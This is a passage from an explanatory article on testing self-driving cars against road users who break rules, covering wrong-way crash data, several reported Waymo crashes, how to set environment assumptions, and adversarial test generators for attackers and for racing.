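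The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways, United States, 2014–2023* (2026) reports 4,164 fatal wrong-way crashes and 5,730 deaths over those ten years. The 520 crashes in 2023 made up 4.6% of all fatal crashes on divided highways. A test without wrong-way drivers therefore leaves out the kind of encounter that leads to these crashes.

### Four crashes with driverless cars

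Other people also break rules around driverless cars. In Atlanta in September 2026, a car moved into the lane of a Waymo waiting at a red light and hit it from behind, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a copy of the company's report to the federal regulator. A month earlier, a driver in Denver also hit a Waymo from behind. Police cited the driver for following too closely, and Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Both crashes resemble the earlier example of the driver with the phone. Engineers probably can't learn much from the Atlanta crash, but they would want to know how abruptly the Waymo in Denver had slowed down.

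A crash in Los Angeles in July is harder to judge. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports Waymo's account that a car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. A local report was headlined *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026), although the police were still investigating. Even if Waymo's account is right, its car may have had time to brake or move aside.

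In January, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child suffered minor injuries. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* notes that double parking is illegal in California and that the child wasn't using the nearby crosswalk. The federal regulator, NHTSA, is nevertheless investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school.

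A test that allows only lawful behaviour would exclude all four encounters, although the one in Santa Monica may well reveal a fault. It would also exclude some driverless cars. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* describes a Waymo that drove into moving traffic on red and was avoided by nearby drivers. Waymo said the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane.

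### Too weak or too strong

If an assumption is too weak, the adversary can cause failures that no controller could prevent, and the search program returns these trivial failures. For example, if other drivers may run into a stationary ego, the program will find crashes like the one in Atlanta. Engineers then spend time on recordings that reveal no fault, or they make the ego worse. They might make it creep forward whenever a car approaches from behind, which could take it into the junction on a red light.

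If an assumption is too strong, it hides real bugs. Suppose the ego's software measures the speed of the car ahead but drops the minus sign when that car is reversing. The ego is driving forwards at 5 m/s, the lead car is reversing towards it at 5 m/s, and their front bumpers are 20 metres apart. With K_p = 1 and K_d = 2, the cruise controller computes

with the minus sign: (20 − 4.7) + 2 × (−5 − 5) = −4.7

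without it: (20 − 4.7) + 2 × (5 − 5) = 15.3

The first command makes the ego brake, and the second makes it speed up towards the reversing car. If the ego brakes immediately at 6 m/s², it stops with about 9 metres to spare, which is enough for the reversing driver, if attentive, to notice the ego and stop too. So this bug can turn a harmless encounter into a crash. But Qin and colleagues set a minimum speed that prevents the lead car from reversing, so their test could not find the bug.

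Testers have a reason to prefer assumptions that are too weak over ones that are too strong, because engineers can check a recorded crash with a reference driver and discard it if it is trivial, but they can't check a bug that the tests never triggered. However, assumptions that are too weak can also hide bugs, because a search program that has found an easy crash often keeps returning to it and uses up the simulation budget.

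### After an assumption fails

Testers can keep an assumption and still ask what the ego should do when someone breaks it. Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for automatically generated controllers, which also make sense for a car:

- "Be Correct!" If the lead car keeps to its rules, the ego must not hit it.
- "Don't be Lazy!" If the lead car breaks a rule, the ego must still avoid a crash wherever it can.
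- "Never Give Up!" If the ego can't guarantee that there will be no crash, it should still try to prevent one, because the other driver may not do the worst possible thing. A driver who is reversing may stop on hearing a horn.
- "Cooperate!" The ego should help others to keep the rules. If it lets a driver across to an exit, that driver won't miss the exit and be tempted to reverse.

The usual formula, assumption → guarantee, expresses only the first goal. Bloem and colleagues show this by scoring the possible outcomes, where only the order of the scores matters. Here are their scores, applied to driving, with a revised version that rewards the ego for avoiding a crash in every case:

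| Outcome | Usual score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Others keep the rules, ego crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Others keep the rules, ego doesn't crash | 1 | 2 |
| Others break a rule, ego crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Others break a rule, ego doesn't crash | 1 | 2 |

The usual scores give the ego no credit for driving well once another road user has broken a rule. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system could stop serving all of them and still satisfy its formula. Similarly, if the assumption includes the speed limit and the lead car exceeds it by 1 km/h for a moment, the ego could stop braking for the rest of the run.

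The revised scores still treat every violation alike. Bloem and colleagues also review methods in which a small violation by the environment should cause only a small failure by the system. Another approach requires the system to cope with up to k violations in a row, as long as it then gets enough time to recover. In the car-following test, the lead car might brake harder than b_max up to k times before the ego gets a period without such braking to restore its gap. None of the approaches they review achieves all four goals.

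A test program that discards every run in which the adversary breaks a rule, as *KG-ASG* discards unlawful paths, can't reveal whether the ego vehicle stops avoiding collisions after a violation. Testers could instead let these runs continue, group them separately, and judge them by a different standard.

### Relaxing one rule at a time

Testers can start with all the rules in force, then lift one at a time while keeping the others. If the ego vehicle begins to crash when cross traffic may run red lights, engineers know to look at how it handles cross traffic when its own light is green. If the rules are ranked, testers might lift the least important first. For twelve rules, this takes twelve series of tests beyond the initial one, whereas testing every combination would take 4,096.

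Testing one broken rule at a time saves a lot of work but misses faults that appear only when people break two rules at once. In Santa Monica, for example, an SUV was double-parked while a child was crossing away from the crosswalk. Testers need another 66 series of tests to cover every pair of twelve rules.

When testers drop a rule, they usually need to replace it with a milder limit, and accident data can help them choose one. In data from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, about 70% of wrong-way drivers were over the usual legal alcohol limit, and 81% of them crashed in the dark. RSS requires both cars to brake when they approach each other, but testers shouldn't count on a drunk driver to brake. They can instead have the adversary drive straight on at a steady speed.

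Suppose the ego and a wrong-way driver approach each other at 30 m/s each, and the ego detects the other car 200 metres away. It reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The cars still meet after 3.7 seconds, so an ego that can't leave its lane can't satisfy "no crash". It can satisfy a weaker demand, that whenever a wrong-way car is approaching, the ego brakes hard within a second:

G(wrong-way car approaching → F[0,1](braking ≥ 6 m/s²))

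Braking reduces the ego's closing speed at impact from 60 to 44 m/s, which cuts the energy of the crash by almost half. If the next lane or the shoulder is free, testers can also require the ego to steer out of the way. Moving 3.5 metres sideways takes about 2.2 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². An ego that also brakes has about half a second to spare, provided the other driver stays in lane.

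Testers can also set a limit on impact speed, but no single limit suits every encounter. A limit of 10 m/s is impossible to meet here and far too generous in a car park. Testers could instead require the ego's impact speed to be within 1 m/s of the lowest it could have achieved with prompt full braking.

Demands of this kind cover only what happens after the danger appears. Suppose a child runs out 8 metres ahead of the ego, which reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego was travelling at 10 m/s, it hits the child at 8 m/s. If it was travelling at 6 m/s, it stops 2 metres short. It brakes equally promptly in both cases, but 10 m/s was too fast for the street. NHTSA's question about caution in Santa Monica concerns how the car was driving before the danger appeared. Testers therefore need a separate demand for that period, such as a maximum speed past parked vehicles near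 a school.

### What the ego can still do about a reversing car

Suppose the ego is again stationary, 10 metres behind a lead car that accelerates backwards at 2 m/s². An ego that can only speed up and brake can't avoid the crash, but testers can still set some requirement for its behaviour.

The ego vehicle must not drive towards the other car. Testers can enforce this by limiting the impact speed, because the impact is harder if the ego vehicle is rolling forward than if it is standing still.

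The ego can also sound its horn. Suppose the other driver reacts one second after hearing it and brakes at 6 m/s². If the horn sounds h seconds after the car starts to reverse, the car has covered (1 + h)² metres by the time the driver brakes, and it needs another (1 + h)² / 3 metres to stop. The two distances must add up to less than 10 metres:

(4/3) × (1 + h)² < 10, so h < 1.7 s

Sounding the horn may not prevent the crash, because the driver may ignore it. But the ego can always meet a requirement to sound the horn within 1.7 seconds, and doing so prevents the crash if the driver responds. Investigators of the Las Vegas shuttle crash criticised the lack of quick access to a control that could have sounded the horn.

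If the ego has a reverse gear and the road behind it is clear, testers can require it to avoid the crash. As the earlier calculation showed, an ego that reacts within half a second can avoid it. If another car is stopped behind it, the ego should stay still with its brakes on, so that the impact is less likely to push it into that car.

On an expressway, the ego will usually approach a reversing car from farther away. Suppose it is driving at 25 m/s when it detects a car 200 metres ahead that is reversing at 5 m/s. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², it stops after 77 metres. The other car covers 26 metres in that time, which leaves 97 metres between them. The reversing car needs another 19 seconds to reach the ego, so the ego has time to sound its horn or change lanes. Testers can therefore allow reversing if they limit how fast the lead car reverses and how close to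 the ego it starts.

### Deliberate attackers

Some people may break the rules to harm a driverless car or its passengers. Traffic law is the wrong restriction for such an adversary, since a fine won't deter someone who is prepared to cause a crash.

An attacker with no limits would always win, so testers can limit the attacker's resources, knowledge or goals. An attacker may have only one car, may know little about the software in the victim's car, or may need to get away without arousing suspicion. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, by Song, Ozmen and colleagues, describes ACERO, a simulation tool that applies the last of these limits. ACERO searches for driving that looks innocent but makes the victim's car violate a safety requirement. The attacker must stay unharmed, obey traffic signals and drive in the correct lane.

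These rules resemble the ones Qin and colleagues use, but the reason for them is different. The attacker in ACERO obeys the law to avoid blame, so the rules only suit attackers who care about blame. Song and colleagues let users switch the rules off to model attackers who don't. ACERO also groups similar attacks so that developers can look for a common cause and fix it.

Some attacks need almost no resources. A person can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. No safe controller would drive on, so testers can't require the robotaxi to keep moving, but they can require it to stop smoothly and call for help. If a driver rams the robotaxi, engineers can only try to reduce the harm, as they would with a wrong-way driver.

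### Racing

In autonomous racing, aggressive opponents are normal. A racing car that gives way to everyone is safe but never wins, so testers need an adversary that competes hard. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated race held in June 2021. The best 14 of 16 teams had lapped within half a second of each other when alone on the track, but with several cars on the track, 12 teams were disqualified for causing crashes. So even racing has an environment assumption, which is that drivers may compete hard but not cause crashes.

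Bak and colleagues test overtaking with two simulated cars that run the same software. The opponent starts in front. Every second, the test program makes it drive either 20% below or 20% above the speed its software commands. The test program can't make the opponent stop dead or turn round. The opponent can still get in the way, especially as one of the five driving programs tested tries to block other cars.

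Two choices a second apart already give four possible races, and a minute of racing gives about 10¹⁸. The program therefore saves the state of the simulation every second and returns to earlier states to try something else. It chooses where to continue as follows:

1. It draws a random point on a chart with two axes, the ego's progress around the track and the opponent's lead.
2. It finds the saved state closest to that point.
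3. It simulates one more second from there with the slower opponent and one with the faster opponent, and saves both results.

This spreads the search around the whole track, whereas random choices tend to produce many similar crashes in the first few bends. Bak and colleagues found collisions with all five driving programs. For one program, the method found 52 distinct crashes, compared with 21 for random choices. They chose not to guide the search by robustness values because fast racing cars always drive close to the edge of the track, so their robustness is low even when they drive well.

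The test program overrides the opponent's speed, so a crash between two copies of the same software can leave some doubt about which program is at fault, although Bak and colleagues argue that it leaves none. For example, the test program might send the opponent into a bend 20% too fast, causing it to slide into the ego. The opponent's software did not set that speed, and engineers would still have to check whether the ego could have avoided the crash.
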